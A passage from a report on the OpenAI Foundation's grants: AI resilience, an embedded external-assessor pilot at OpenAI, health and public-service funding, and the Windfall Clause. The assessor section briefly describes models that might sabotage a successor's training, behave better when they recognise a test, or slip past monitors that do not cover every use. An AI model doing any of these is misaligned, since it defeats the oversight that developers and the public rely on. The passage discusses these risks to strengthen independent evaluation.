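The program has four areas, which Zaremba says the foundation chose because the risks are large and near-term and work on them could have an immediate effect. The foundation regards AI's effects on the economy as part of the same agenda but handles them in a separate program.

In biology, the foundation aims to prevent engineered pandemics. It favors defenses that do not depend on knowing the pathogen in advance, since AI could help an attacker create many different ones. A good mask or an indoor air cleaner works against almost any airborne pathogen, while a vaccine protects against the viruses it was designed for. The foundation also wants to spot unfamiliar outbreaks early and make it harder for attackers to get expertise, equipment and materials.

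In cybersecurity, the foundation expects to focus on important organizations that cannot afford strong defenses. A small water utility, for example, may have nobody to run the AI tools that large companies can pay for to find and fix flaws in their software. The foundation also wants to prepare for new security problems that AGI might bring.

OpenAI itself has a much larger program for similar organizations. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* describes a $1 billion commitment, made in September 2026, to help defend essential services. It covers subsidized access to the company's cybersecurity models and products, training, technical support and partnerships. A discount can be useful, but it costs OpenAI less than its stated value if the list price is well above the cost of running the models. It also brings in users who may later pay full price. A cash grant from the foundation could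 pay for a security engineer or a competitor's software.

The third area, model safety, is the closest to what OpenAI's founders had in mind. It concerns whether models are truthful, reliable and aligned with what people want, rather than deceiving people and pursuing goals of their own. The foundation wants to support alignment research, independent evaluators and public checks on how companies deploy models.

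The last area is AI's effect on young people. The foundation plans to start with independent research on how AI affects learning, development and human relationships. It hopes the results will guide product design, schools' decisions about AI and families' choices about whether to use it. This work could produce evidence quickly, because many children already use AI. It also matters commercially to OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, so researchers will need the freedom to publish unwelcome results.

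Only model safety is mainly about permanent loss of human control. Research on young people concerns harms that are already possible, as does most of the cybersecurity work, except preparation for AGI. Biosecurity addresses both present harms and long-term risks. Better air filters would reduce ordinary winter infections and could also help in a pandemic bad enough to do lasting damage to civilization. A donor who worries mostly about long-term risk could therefore support about half of this agenda without hesitation.

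### Where the $130 million stands

In June, Zaremba promised that the foundation would announce these grants soon. He did not name the recipients, say how the grants were divided among the four areas, or explain how the foundation had found the organizations. The foundation still had not published a list by the start of November.

AI resilience accounts for about 13 percent of the $1 billion in grants that the foundation had approved by early December, if that sum includes the full $130 million. But IT之家 reported only combined totals for all programs, which don't show how much of the $130 million the foundation has paid.

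If the foundation split the money equally, model safety would receive about $33 million, less than half of what Coefficient Giving awarded Redwood Research alone over two years. Putting most of the money into model safety would immediately make the foundation one of the largest funders of that work. Outsiders cannot tell which is closer to the actual split without a list of grants that gives amounts and purposes.

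### Outside assessors inside OpenAI

The foundation plans to fund independent evaluators, but it is unclear how freely they can judge OpenAI while depending on it. Some evidence comes from a pilot program the company announced in November 2026, in which four organizations are placing staff inside OpenAI to examine its safety work.

Since GPT-4, OpenAI has given some outside organizations early versions of its models to test. For GPT-5, it arranged outside tests for deception and for skills such as hacking and planning laboratory work. These tests took place before a release, but the danger can arise much earlier.

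Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives several reasons why testing a finished model is too late. A model could do harm while only the company's staff are using it, for example by sabotaging the training of its successor. The risk also depends on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. And a model may recognize that it is being tested and behave better than usual. Apollo argues that OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face arose too early in development for final tests to have caught it, and that evaluators need the same access as employees.

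On September 12, after that incident, Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Ten days later, OpenAI published four areas it wanted assessors to examine and seven principles for their work. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that one principle gives the company time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This delay makes sense for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but there is less reason for it if assessors find that OpenAI's own safety tests are weak.

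The pilot divides the work as follows.

| Assessor | What it examines | Arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their own alignment or human control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR, which studies how much AI systems can do without human help | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, then the company's monitoring | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
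| Transluce, a nonprofit research lab | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December |
| Goodfire, an interpretability company | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

In reinforcement learning, the kind of training that worries Christiano, a model tries many actions and learns from rewards.

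### Who pays the assessors

Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI pays for computing and provides devices and a temporary workspace. OpenAI also has to approve the people Transluce sends and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

It is less clear who pays for the other assessors' work. OpenAI is supplying Apollo with computing power and staff support. Apollo has also received OpenAI's money indirectly through the AI Safety Fund, where OpenAI is one of at least eight donors.

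Goodfire's position is the most awkward. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks its role looks much like contract work. Mowshowitz also cites a press report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests Goodfire values its independence, but an evaluator is in a difficult position when the company it evaluates might offer to buy it. Goodfire's work may still make OpenAI's models safer, but it is closer to consulting than to inspection.

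OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for disclosing conflicts and for "cool off periods". Such periods usually require people to wait before moving between an inspector and the company it inspects. They help because an assessor who hopes to join OpenAI soon has a reason to be lenient. But they deal with individual careers, whereas a grant or contract affects the whole organization, including staff who would never want to work at OpenAI.

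### Who controls the findings

Transluce has editorial control of its report, subject to two limits. OpenAI sees the report in advance and can ask for redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The second limit is serious because Apollo and others expect some of the worst risks to arise from internal use.

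Apollo has similar terms. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is evidence for a conclusion, but cannot request removals merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls these "meta-transparency" rights and treats them as essential.

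Accurate statements about missing evidence are a real protection. A reader who learns that OpenAI withheld half the evidence on a question will trust the answer less, and OpenAI will know that when it decides what to withhold. But a report full of such statements may not help anyone decide whether a model is safe.

Companies commonly control which confidential details can be disclosed. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) drew on access to several companies' most capable internal models. METR wrote a private report for each company, which then approved the non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote its own public report.

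Transluce's unredacted findings will go to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which now includes Christiano. Transluce can also take disputes about access and redactions to the committee. The committee's role is one of the better features of the pilot, because it can stop a release and will see findings that the public cannot.

### What critics say

Most criticism of the pilot concerns access rather than pay. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale. Von Arx said that the assessors had very narrow assignments, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

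Apollo's staff can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee who thinks a safety test is a sham would struggle to tell Apollo in confidence.

Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers OpenAI fired in October, had been its technical contact for two outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's September promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. Korbak is in a dispute with OpenAI, which denies that the firings were about safety concerns. But some of the assessors also say the access falls short, and Transluce says its own access is not comparable to an employee's.

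Apollo had already said that the terms did not meet its standard for a credible embedded evaluation. On December 4, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's further complaint that OpenAI had narrowed the assessment so much that Apollo might be unable to reach a conclusion. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI treated the job as covering "one part of one model's training".

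OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to more employees. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot because nobody forced OpenAI to choose credible assessors and let them in, but insists that the pilot does not fulfil Altman's promise.

Apollo's complaint is encouraging in that Apollo criticized OpenAI publicly in the middle of an assessment, even though it depends on OpenAI for access. This took some courage, because OpenAI decides whether to invite Apollo back. Transluce has a similar incentive to be careful, because it hopes to carry out a broader assessment in early 2027 and has not yet settled the details with OpenAI.

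Refusing OpenAI's money therefore removes only part of the conflict of interest. Companies pay their financial auditors, but audits are still credible enough to be useful because the law requires them, professional standards define them and investors can sue over bad ones. None of this applies to AI assessors at OpenAI, who work by agreement with the company, which decides how much they see.

### Could the foundation fund evaluators safely?

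An evaluator that depends on OpenAI for access would also have a financial tie to the OpenAI Foundation if it accepted a grant. The foundation's board would be paying the evaluator while its safety committee settled the evaluator's disputes with OpenAI. A damning report could also lower the value of the foundation's stake in OpenAI.

How much this matters depends on how much of the recipient's budget the grant covers. If an evaluator spends $10 million a year and $1 million of that comes from the foundation, losing the grant would mean cutting a few jobs. If $7 million comes from the foundation, losing it might force the evaluator to close. Everyone working there would know this, so the foundation could influence them without making a threat.

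The foundation could reduce the problem by giving evaluators several years' money in advance, so that it could not punish a harsh report by cutting off funds, and by limiting its share of any evaluator's budget. It could also let someone else choose the recipients, as in the Alignment Project, where OpenAI is a minority donor and a government institute is in charge of selection. A similar fund for evaluators would give them money that came from OpenAI without making them answer to OpenAI's directors. The foundation would have less control over how its grants advance its strategy, which is an advantage for this kind of work.

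### Does company money add to the field?

The simplest argument for these grants is that those who create a risk should pay to reduce it. Otherwise, taxpayers and unrelated donors bear the cost while AI companies keep the revenue.

Plenty of safety work also remains unfunded. Schmidt Sciences argues that safety funding falls far short of what future risks require and that university researchers lack the resources to contribute effectively. It funds this field, so it has some interest in saying this, but the Alignment Project's figures support the claim. The project turned down more than 700 applications, including 41 that had passed its first round of selection. If the whole £27 million had gone to the 60 winners, the average grant would have been £450,000 and OpenAI's contribution would have paid for about 12 of them. The project presumably kept some money for later rounds, in which case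 the average was lower and OpenAI's contribution would have paid for more grants.

AI companies can also give resources that other donors cannot. OpenAI supplies access to its models through a program that Schmidt Sciences runs for academics. Even with a large cash grant, a university team needs OpenAI's permission to study its unreleased models. Amazon Web Services, a donor to the Alignment Project, is one of the world's largest sellers of computing power.

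Safety funding from AI companies could crowd out other donors, who may decide that their money is no longer needed. A donor who applied Coefficient Giving's test of neglectedness would be right to give somewhat less to a subject that OpenAI already funded well. There is little evidence of crowding out so far. Microsoft, the Australian government's AI safety institute and several private funders joined the Alignment Project at the same time as OpenAI, and together contributed over half of the £12 million in new money. Coefficient Giving's spending has also been growing quickly. But nobody can observe what donors would have given if the companies had not funded safety work.

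The risk that funders steer research is more serious. OpenAI chose the Fast Grants' subjects, all of which were technical problems its own researchers wanted to solve. Judging by their titles, none of the 11 AI Safety Fund projects examines whether companies should slow down or face more legal liability. That is unsurprising for funds that support technical research, and much of the work is valuable. The work can also help the companies commercially, since a model that follows instructions more reliably is a better product. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback began as alignment research and helped make ChatGPT possible.

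An independent selection process can widen the range of work that AI companies' money supports. The Alignment Project's grants to LawZero and to economists do not look like ones OpenAI would have chosen for its own benefit. But the project funds ways of making AI safe to build, so researchers who think companies should stop building it will need other funding.

Company grants may do the most good if independent donors respond by changing what they fund rather than giving less. If OpenAI and its rivals pay for monitors, benchmarks and interpretability, Tallinn and Coefficient Giving can spend more on liability law, limits on the speed of AI development and investigations of the companies. To do that well, they would need to know which technical projects the OpenAI Foundation has already funded.

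## The OpenAI Foundation's grants for health research and public services

The OpenAI Foundation has disclosed much more about its grants for spreading AI's benefits than about its safety grants. Between April and December 2026 it announced roughly $400 million to $500 million in grants for health research and public services and named many of the recipients. Most of the money pays for things that many people can use at once, such as scientific data, weather forecasts and software that one city can copy from another.

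### AI for Alzheimer's

The foundation's first health program began in April 2026. In *AI for Alzheimer's*, Trefethen wrote that the foundation was finalizing more than $100 million in grants to six research institutions.

Trefethen chose Alzheimer's partly because medicine has made so little progress against it. Death rates from cardiovascular disease, infections and cancer have fallen since 1960, while the rate for Alzheimer's has risen slightly, according to foundation figures reported by Local News Matters (2026). Researchers have tested more than 100 Alzheimer's drugs in clinical trials since 2000, and almost all did not work or had unwanted side effects. Trefethen attributes this to the disease's many causes, which interact over decades, and argues that AI is well suited to such complexity because it can combine many kinds of data.

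The program has five lines of research:

1. **Mapping the causes.** The Arc Institute, a research nonprofit in Palo Alto, exposes laboratory-grown brain tissue to combinations of genetic and environmental risk factors. It trains AI models on the results, and the models help choose the next experiments.
2. **Designing drugs.** The Institute for Protein Design at the University of Washington uses AI to design molecules that act on proteins involved in the disease. Researchers then test them in cells, tissues and animals.
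3. **Building open datasets.** EvE Bio, a nonprofit, measures how compounds act on many biological targets.
4. **Finding biomarkers.** The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) looks for signs in blood and other samples that could reveal the disease earlier or show whether a drug is working.
5. **Testing old treatments.** Some evidence suggests that lithium orotate, a lithium salt, and an off-patent shingles vaccine might help, but nobody has run the trials needed to find out.

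The case for charitable funding is clearest for the last line. Once a patent expires, any manufacturer can sell the product, so a company that paid for a large trial would share the resulting sales with competitors that paid nothing. This line also depends least on AI. Gizmodo's *The OpenAI Foundation’s New Alzheimer’s Effort* welcomed the whole program for its funding: "You know what speeds up medical research? Money."

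Trefethen also calls Alzheimer's a clear test of whether AI can change what is possible in human health. That is a good reason to concentrate the money, because failure against a single disease is hard to hide. A funder that spreads $100 million over 20 diseases can nearly always point to a success somewhere. The claim that AI is well suited to Alzheimer's research is more speculative, because data on living brains are scarce and a prevention trial takes years however quickly AI designs the drug.

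### Public Data for Health

The second program began in September 2026 with more than $125 million in grants. It is based on the idea that biology now needs new observations as well as more intelligent models. In parts of mathematics, an AI system can make a discovery and check it without collecting data, but someone has to find out what a proposed drug does in a living body. Mahajan and Trefethen therefore expect many of the remaining breakthroughs to come from pairing better models with more data.

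They acknowledge that AI can sometimes recover hidden structure from incomplete evidence with "astonishing efficiency", so better models may make some expensive datasets unnecessary. Data are a safer investment where researchers can currently only guess at what matters. The University of North Carolina (UNC) is working on one such problem with a $40 million grant, nearly a third of the program's initial money. Designers of personalized cancer vaccines sequence a patient's tumor and predict which targets will appear on the surface of its cells. UNC will measure those targets directly in hundreds of tumors and test how strongly patients' immune systems respond to them. It will also compare vaccine formulations in trials for triple-negative breast cancer, according to ABC7's *OpenAI foundation gifts UNC Lineberger a $40M grant for research* (2026).

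Another recipient, CTD Commons, will try to acquire the Common Technical Documents for failed drugs and release them to everyone. Drug developers compile these documents, which cover animal tests, manufacturing and correspondence with the US Food and Drug Administration. When a drug fails, most of this information stays private, and another company may repeat the mistake. The data could be a bargain because the experiments are already paid for, but a company has little reason to share what it learned with competitors.

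The program's argument that no single institution will pay for such data is true of most companies and universities, but governments fund some very large datasets. The US National Institutes of Health runs All of Us, which offers researchers genetic and medical data from more than 747,000 people, according to Foley & Lardner's *NIH's "All of Us" Milestone*. The foundation therefore has to find gaps in what governments fund.

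### OpenADMET's prediction contests

OpenADMET shows how a public dataset might lead to better drugs. ADMET stands for absorption, distribution, metabolism, excretion and toxicity, which together describe how the body processes a drug and how toxic the drug is. A molecule that works well against a disease in a dish may still be useless as a drug because the gut does not absorb it or the liver breaks it down within minutes.

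The project measures how molecules interact with "anti-targets", proteins that a drug should not affect. One example is PXR, a human protein that detects foreign chemicals and switches on enzymes that break them down. A medicine that activates PXR can make the body clear other medicines too quickly. If chemists could predict these interactions from a molecule's structure, they could discard or redesign bad candidates before making them.

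OpenADMET tests such predictions through blind challenges. Entrants receive the structures of molecules and submit predictions, which the organizers compare with laboratory results they have kept secret. Secrecy matters because a model can score well on published results by memorizing them. If a model predicted 95 percent of published results correctly but only 60 percent of hidden ones, a company would be unwise to trust it with a new drug.

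In April 2026 OpenADMET launched a PXR challenge with one track for predicting a molecule's activity and another for predicting structures. It had already released four open models and seven datasets.

These contests are modeled on CASP, a long-running competition to predict the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold2, an AI system from Google DeepMind, learned from a public archive of protein structures and showed its ability at CASP. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because most proteins in CASP had one shape to predict, while ADMET covers many properties, and measurements of some vary with the laboratory's method. Even a perfect ADMET model would not show whether a drug acts on the right cause of a disease, which has been a central problem in Alzheimer's research.

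OpenADMET also casts some doubt on the claim that nobody else would pay. According to OpenADMET, its initial funding came from ARPA-H, a US government health research agency. Expanding a project that already had public funding lowers the risk of failure but makes it harder to know what the foundation's grant adds.

### Who can use the data

The foundation wants its datasets to be broadly accessible, with privacy protections for patient data. OpenADMET can post its measurements of molecules online without revealing any patient's information. UNC plans to remove identifying details from its data before making them public.

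The problem is harder for PRISMA, a study of pregnancy and early childhood in Ghana, Kenya, India, Nigeria, Pakistan, Zambia and the United States. It has enrolled 20,000 mother-child pairs and collects ultrasound scans, infection tests and measurements of nutrients and pollutants. The foundation gave it $74.8 million, according to GW Today's *OpenAI Foundation $74.8 Million Grant Supports Milken Institute SPH Research Consortium* (2026). An unusual combination of medical details can identify a woman even without her name, so releasing the data openly could harm participants.

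PRISMA will also use the grant to build a repository of biological specimens. Unlike copying a data file, testing a blood sample uses some of it up, so someone has to decide which studies get the samples. The countries that supplied them have an interest in that decision.

### Services for patients, farmers and cities

In August 2026 the foundation launched its Civil Society and Philanthropy program, which helps organizations use AI on problems people have now. The program's first commitment was $100 million to the Common Health Coalition, a US health collaborative. The coalition's initial goal is to double hepatitis C cure rates in Alabama, Illinois, Louisiana and Massachusetts. Makanju notes in *AI for Civil Society and Philanthropy* that two-thirds of Americans with the disease remain untreated, even though a highly effective cure has existed for more than a decade. The coalition's AI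 tools would search records for patients who have dropped out of care and help staff reconnect with them.

The foundation is spending another $60 million on weather and crop disease forecasts for small farms in East Africa and South and Southeast Asia. Conventional forecasting needs supercomputers that many poorer countries cannot afford, while AI models can match its accuracy with far less computing. The University of Chicago and the University of California, Berkeley will help national weather agencies predict events such as the start of the monsoon, so that farmers do not plant during a false start and lose the crop to a dry spell. Other recipients will turn the forecasts into advice and send it by phone. AIM for Scale, one of the six recipients, is receiving $10 million (Toler, *AIM for Scale receives $10 million to bring AI-powered weather services*).

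The OpenAI Foundation aims to reach 100 million farmers with AI forecasts in three years, at a cost to the foundation of 60 cents per farmer. Governments will also pay part of the cost. The foundation's *AI forecasting for smallholder farmers* (2026) cites several randomized trials in which timely forecasts changed farmers' decisions, with promising signs of higher incomes and smaller crop losses. This is better evidence than most of the foundation's programs have. But the 100 million will include farmers who receive a text message too late for it to be useful.

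Such services also have to work in farmers' own languages. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation joined a coalition of 60 organizations, convened by the Gates Foundation, that aims to make AI usable by voice and text for 3.4 billion people whose languages current models handle poorly. Translation errors can be dangerous, as Pollard (2026) shows in *Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets*. When a pregnant woman in Malawi says that her water has broken, a model could translate this as having "thrown away water". The coalition plans to make openly licensed language data available to any developer, and each member decides what to contribute.

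### The Rockefeller partnership

In October 2026 the Rockefeller Foundation and the OpenAI Foundation launched Cities Deliver, a $50 million open call for organizations that help city governments use AI. The call covers public health, economic mobility, environmental resilience and civic engagement. It follows Rockefeller projects such as a flood-alert system in Rio de Janeiro and dengue forecasts in Cali, Colombia.

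It is unclear how much of the $50 million each foundation is paying. RF Catalytic Capital, a Rockefeller affiliate, makes the grants and sets their size, so the OpenAI Foundation is paying into a program that another funder manages, much as OpenAI did with the Alignment Project.

Grants range from $500,000 to $2 million, so the program could fund 25 to 100 projects if all the money goes to grants. Smaller awards support a first pilot in a city, and larger ones expand projects with early results. Applications were due November 29 and required a letter from a city official with authority over the service. The funded work should run from May 2027 to April 2029, so there are no results yet.

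Nonprofit Brief's *Cities Deliver AI Grants* (2026) sets out the main rules. Recipients must release the software they build under an open license, which lets other cities copy it. They cannot pass grant money to the city or spend it on physical equipment. For example, a group working on flood alerts could use the grant to write a program that explains a warning in several languages, but not to buy rain gauges.

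Every project must also make meaningful use of recent generative AI. A dengue forecast based only on conventional machine learning would not qualify, however accurate. This rule is hard to defend, because a city that wants fewer dengue cases should choose whichever method works best. The People-First AI Fund more sensibly does not require its recipients to use AI.

### From a dataset to a patient

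Knowledge is a public good, but a company can use open data to find a drug, patent it and charge a price that many patients cannot pay. The data still help, since the drug might otherwise not exist, and the patent will eventually expire. Until then, whether patients benefit depends on insurers, governments and the company's prices. Personalized cancer vaccines could remain expensive for longer, because a manufacturer has to make a different one for each patient.

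AI tools built on public data may not stay open either. Future Medicine's *How Open Data Is Fueling the AI Drug Discovery Era* recounts that DeepMind published AlphaFold 3 without its code, then released the code for non-commercial use only after scientists protested. The foundation could require anyone who uses its datasets to share the resulting models. That would keep more of the benefit public, but it might drive away drug companies, which pay for most of the trials that turn a discovery into a treatment.

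Hepatitis C has a cure, but many problems can still keep patients from getting it. Software can find a patient who missed an appointment, but it cannot provide insurance or a nearby clinic. The $100 million for the Common Health Coalition is therefore a useful complement to the Alzheimer's program, which is about the same size. The Alzheimer's program's inclusion of old treatments also helps, because if a trial showed that an existing vaccine prevents dementia, health systems could start using it without waiting for a new drug.

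### Demand for AI products

These grants may also benefit OpenAI's business. OpenAI sells GPT-Rosalind, a life science research model that would become more useful as public data improve. In April 2026 the company published a policy report calling for greater access to medical and scientific data, according to Axios' *OpenAI lobbies for expanded AI role in life sciences* (2026). The foundation began paying for such data the same year.

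The data are just as valuable to the public despite the shared interest, and OpenAI's competitors can use them too. The shingles vaccine and lithium trials are also evidence that the foundation doesn't only fund work that needs AI.

The concern is stronger for Cities Deliver. Its rules do not favor OpenAI's models, but they guarantee that every grant creates a use for generative AI. The open-license rule does not cover outside services, so a free program may depend on a commercial model. When the grant ends in 2029, the city or its partner will have to keep paying for that model, replace it or shut down the service. Applicants should have to estimate those costs before they receive any money.

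### The balance with AI safety

| Work | Announced sum | Who pays | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI for Alzheimer's | More than $100 million | OpenAI Foundation | Being finalized in April 2026 |
| Public Data for Health | More than $125 million | OpenAI Foundation, with other funders behind some projects | Initial grants announced |
| PRISMA | $74.8 million (possibly part of the line above) | OpenAI Foundation, after earlier Gates Foundation grants | Granted |
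| Common Health Coalition | $100 million | OpenAI Foundation | Committed |
| Farm forecasts | $60 million | OpenAI Foundation | Recipients announced |
| Cities Deliver | $50 million | OpenAI and Rockefeller foundations, split unclear | Applications closed in November 2026 |
| AI resilience | More than $130 million | OpenAI Foundation | Being finalized in June 2026 |

The health and public service grants total about three or four times the amount announced for AI resilience. Only part of the resilience money is meant for work on keeping advanced AI under human control, so the gap is wider for that work. The gap would be narrower if the foundation has approved safety grants it has not announced.

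There is a reasonable case for this balance. Sick people and poor farmers need help now, and better forecasts would be useful whatever happens to AI. Mark Suzman, the Gates Foundation's chief executive, said the language work would be worth doing "even if AI was frozen right now" (Pollard, 2026, *Gates Foundation warns AI could widen inequality as foundation pledges $1B*). The Gates Foundation doesn't control an AI company, but it has made a similar choice. According to Pollard, it pledged $1 billion over two years for AI in health, education and farming, and puts less emphasis on safeguards. Safety research would also struggle to absorb several hundred million extra dollars quickly. The $130 million alone equals nearly a quarter of what donors gave to the whole field in 2025.

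One argument against the grants for health research is that governments, drug companies and large foundations already fund such research, while few donors fund work on preventing loss of control of AI. Another is that the OpenAI Foundation has a particular duty to fund that work because its wealth comes from a company that helps create the risk. A third is that new Alzheimer's drugs will probably take more than three years to reach patients, and Christiano sees a serious risk of losing control of AI before then. Collecting biological data early makes sense even if powerful AI is close, because future models will need the data and some of it takes years to gather. It is less clear that the foundation should hurry to design drugs with today's models if much better ones are coming.

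The foundation could correct the balance without cutting its health grants. Raising its safety grants to the same level would cost roughly another $300 million, or about 0.2 percent of its reported assets. It would be harder to find enough good safety projects and hire people who can judge them.

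## The Windfall Clause: a promise to give away extreme profits

The Windfall Clause is a proposed agreement in which an AI company promises, long in advance, to donate part of its profits if they ever become extraordinarily large. The contract would fix the amount, whereas the OpenAI Foundation's directors decide how much it gives and when. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI at the University of Oxford, set out the idea. OpenAI and Open Philanthropy were among the funders. No AI company appears to have signed such a clause.

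"The Windfall Clause: Distributing the Benefits of AI for the Common Good" considers a future it describes as unlikely but very disruptive, in which AI does most of the work people now do and a few companies' shareholders receive much of the income. The donated profits could support people who had lost their jobs to AI, including those in countries with no large AI company to tax. The paper does not confidently recommend that companies adopt the clause, and was mainly meant to start a debate about it.

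### How much a company would owe

The clause compares a company's annual profit before income tax with gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. A profit of at least 1 percent of gross world product counts as a windfall. A fixed dollar threshold would work badly if AI made the economy much larger, since a trillion-dollar profit might then be ordinary.

O'Keefe and colleagues illustrate the clause with brackets like those of an income tax. In the formulas below, *p* is the company's annual profit and *W* is gross world product.

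| Profit as a share of gross world product | Rate on profit within the bracket | Total owed for the year |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | 0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | 0.01 × (*p* − 0.001*W*) |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | 0.00009*W* + 0.20 × (*p* − 0.01*W*) |
| Above 10% | 50% | 0.01809*W* + 0.50 × (*p* − 0.1*W*) |

Each rate applies only to the profit inside its bracket, so a company that earns more always keeps more. A company whose profits equaled 2 percent of gross world product would give away about a tenth of them.

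The 1 percent rate would raise little money, but it would get the company used to paying and require the recipients to set up their procedures while the sums were still small. Early payments would also make it harder for the company to argue later that it never meant to be bound.

When the report came out, only the oil company Saudi Aramco earned enough to reach the second bracket. Apple's 2018 profit was about 0.06 percent of gross world product. The report found no company in history that would have reached the third bracket.

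### What Nvidia would owe

Nvidia's earnings show how much profits from AI have grown since 2020, though the chipmaker has not signed a Windfall Clause. It earned $65.3 billion after tax in the quarter it reported in November 2026, which brings its total for four quarters to about $226 billion.

The clause uses profit before tax, which is higher than net income. Nvidia (2026) reported $141.4 billion before tax for the two quarters that ended in July and $50.4 billion for the quarter before those. The latest quarter's net income implies roughly $78 billion more at the company's expected tax rate, for a total of about $270 billion. At least $29 billion of that total came from gains on shares in other companies, so a real contract would need to specify whether such gains count.

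The example below assumes a gross world product of $120 trillion, roughly the current size of the world economy, so the brackets begin at $120 billion, $1.2 trillion and $12 trillion.

| | Nvidia's last four quarters | A company ten times as profitable |
|---|---|---|
| Profit before tax | $270 billion | $2.7 trillion |
| Share of gross world product | 0.225% | 2.25% |
| Owed at the 1% rate | $1.5 billion | $10.8 billion |
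| Owed at the 20% rate | $0 | $300 billion |
| Total owed | $1.5 billion | $310.8 billion |
| Share of profit given away | 0.6% | 11.5% |

A tenfold increase in profit would increase the donation about 200-fold. Nvidia's payment would be modest but still exceed the $1 billion that the OpenAI Foundation pledged to grant in a year.

The brackets apply to each company separately, so the total also depends on how many companies share the profits. A single company that earned $6 trillion would owe about $971 billion, while ten companies that earned $600 billion each would owe $48 billion in total. Workers who lost their jobs to AI would need help in both cases, but the clause would provide substantial money only if one company dominated. The paper describes AI as likely to favor a few very large companies, and the clause is much less useful if that is wrong.

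### Why sign before there is a windfall

A promise to give away hundreds of billions of dollars can cost a company little if it will probably never have to keep it. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a company in 2019 with a 1 percent chance of earning $5 trillion a year (in 2010 dollars) from 2060 onward. If it did, it would owe $488 billion a year. They discount future payments by 10 percent a year, because shareholders care less about money due decades later, and arrive at an expected cost of $649 million. That is about 60 percent more than Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate cash donor of 2015, gave that year.

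This figure is somewhat low. The paper multiplies each payment by 0.9 for every year of delay, but the usual method is to divide by 1.1, which gives about $1.1 billion. The paper's conclusion still holds, since a large technology company could afford either sum.

The report suggests that signing would benefit the company early on, by winning goodwill from customers and helping it recruit researchers who care about the effects of their work. It cites a study in which companies with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38 percent lower wages than those with a poor one, although the two groups may differ in other ways that affect pay.

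Signing could also make governments less inclined to seize the company or tax it heavily. There is a precedent in the Belgian Congo, where Union Minière du Haut-Katanga made so much money from uranium for the atomic bomb that its profits became a political liability. In 1946 the company offered the colonial government a large check for social welfare. The governor turned it down to avoid drawing attention to the size of the profits.

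Signing the clause becomes more expensive as a windfall becomes more likely, which is why O'Keefe and colleagues warned that "the clock is ticking." If a company had a 10 percent chance of owing the same $488 billion a year, starting ten years after signing, the expected cost by the usual method would be about $207 billion, nearly 200 times as much as in the earlier example. The cheapest time to sign has probably passed for the leading AI companies. Nvidia's net income doubled in the past year, and if it kept doubling annually, it would pass 1 percent of gross world product in a little over two years.

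The companies most willing to sign may be the least important signers. "The Windfall Clause" notes that a company's willingness to sign is evidence that it does not expect a windfall soon.

### Whether directors may make the promise

Directors of an ordinary company must act in its interests, so a shareholder might sue them for promising to give its profits away. The report focuses on Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated. Its legal argument has three main steps.

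1. Delaware companies may make charitable gifts, and courts generally defer to directors who believe that a gift will benefit the company, even through something as vague as goodwill.
2. Courts also require gifts to be reasonable. As a guide they use the federal limit on tax deductions for corporate gifts, which the report gives as 10 percent of taxable income. The company in the example above would go slightly over that guide, since it would owe 11.5 percent of its profit.
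3. Courts should judge a decision by what directors could expect when they made it. The relevant cost is therefore the small expected cost at signing, whatever the company ends up paying.

*The Windfall Clause* compares the promise to a grant of stock options. In 2005 Facebook, which had been valued at $100 million earlier that year, granted its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, options that later brought him more than $5.3 billion before tax. That would have been absurd pay for the head of such a small company if anyone had known the outcome, but it was reasonable given what the directors knew.

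The comparison with stock options is helpful but imperfect, because options give an executive a reason to make the company more valuable, while the return on a charitable promise is harder to see. The court record is better support. The report found only a handful of modern challenges to corporate gifts, and no American court had struck down such a gift.

A time limit on lawsuits would also protect the clause. Shareholders would normally have three years from the signing to sue, and later payments would not extend the deadline. Even if they won, a Delaware court would be reluctant to cancel the rights of a charity that had relied on the contract in good faith. However, a court might depart from precedent when faced with such an unusual contract.

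This legal argument was stronger in 2020 than it is now, because directors who tell investors to expect AGI within a few years could not easily argue in court that enormous profits were improbable. But the directors of OpenAI's business and Anthropic have another argument, because both companies are public benefit corporations, whose directors must also weigh a public purpose.

### Ways to avoid paying

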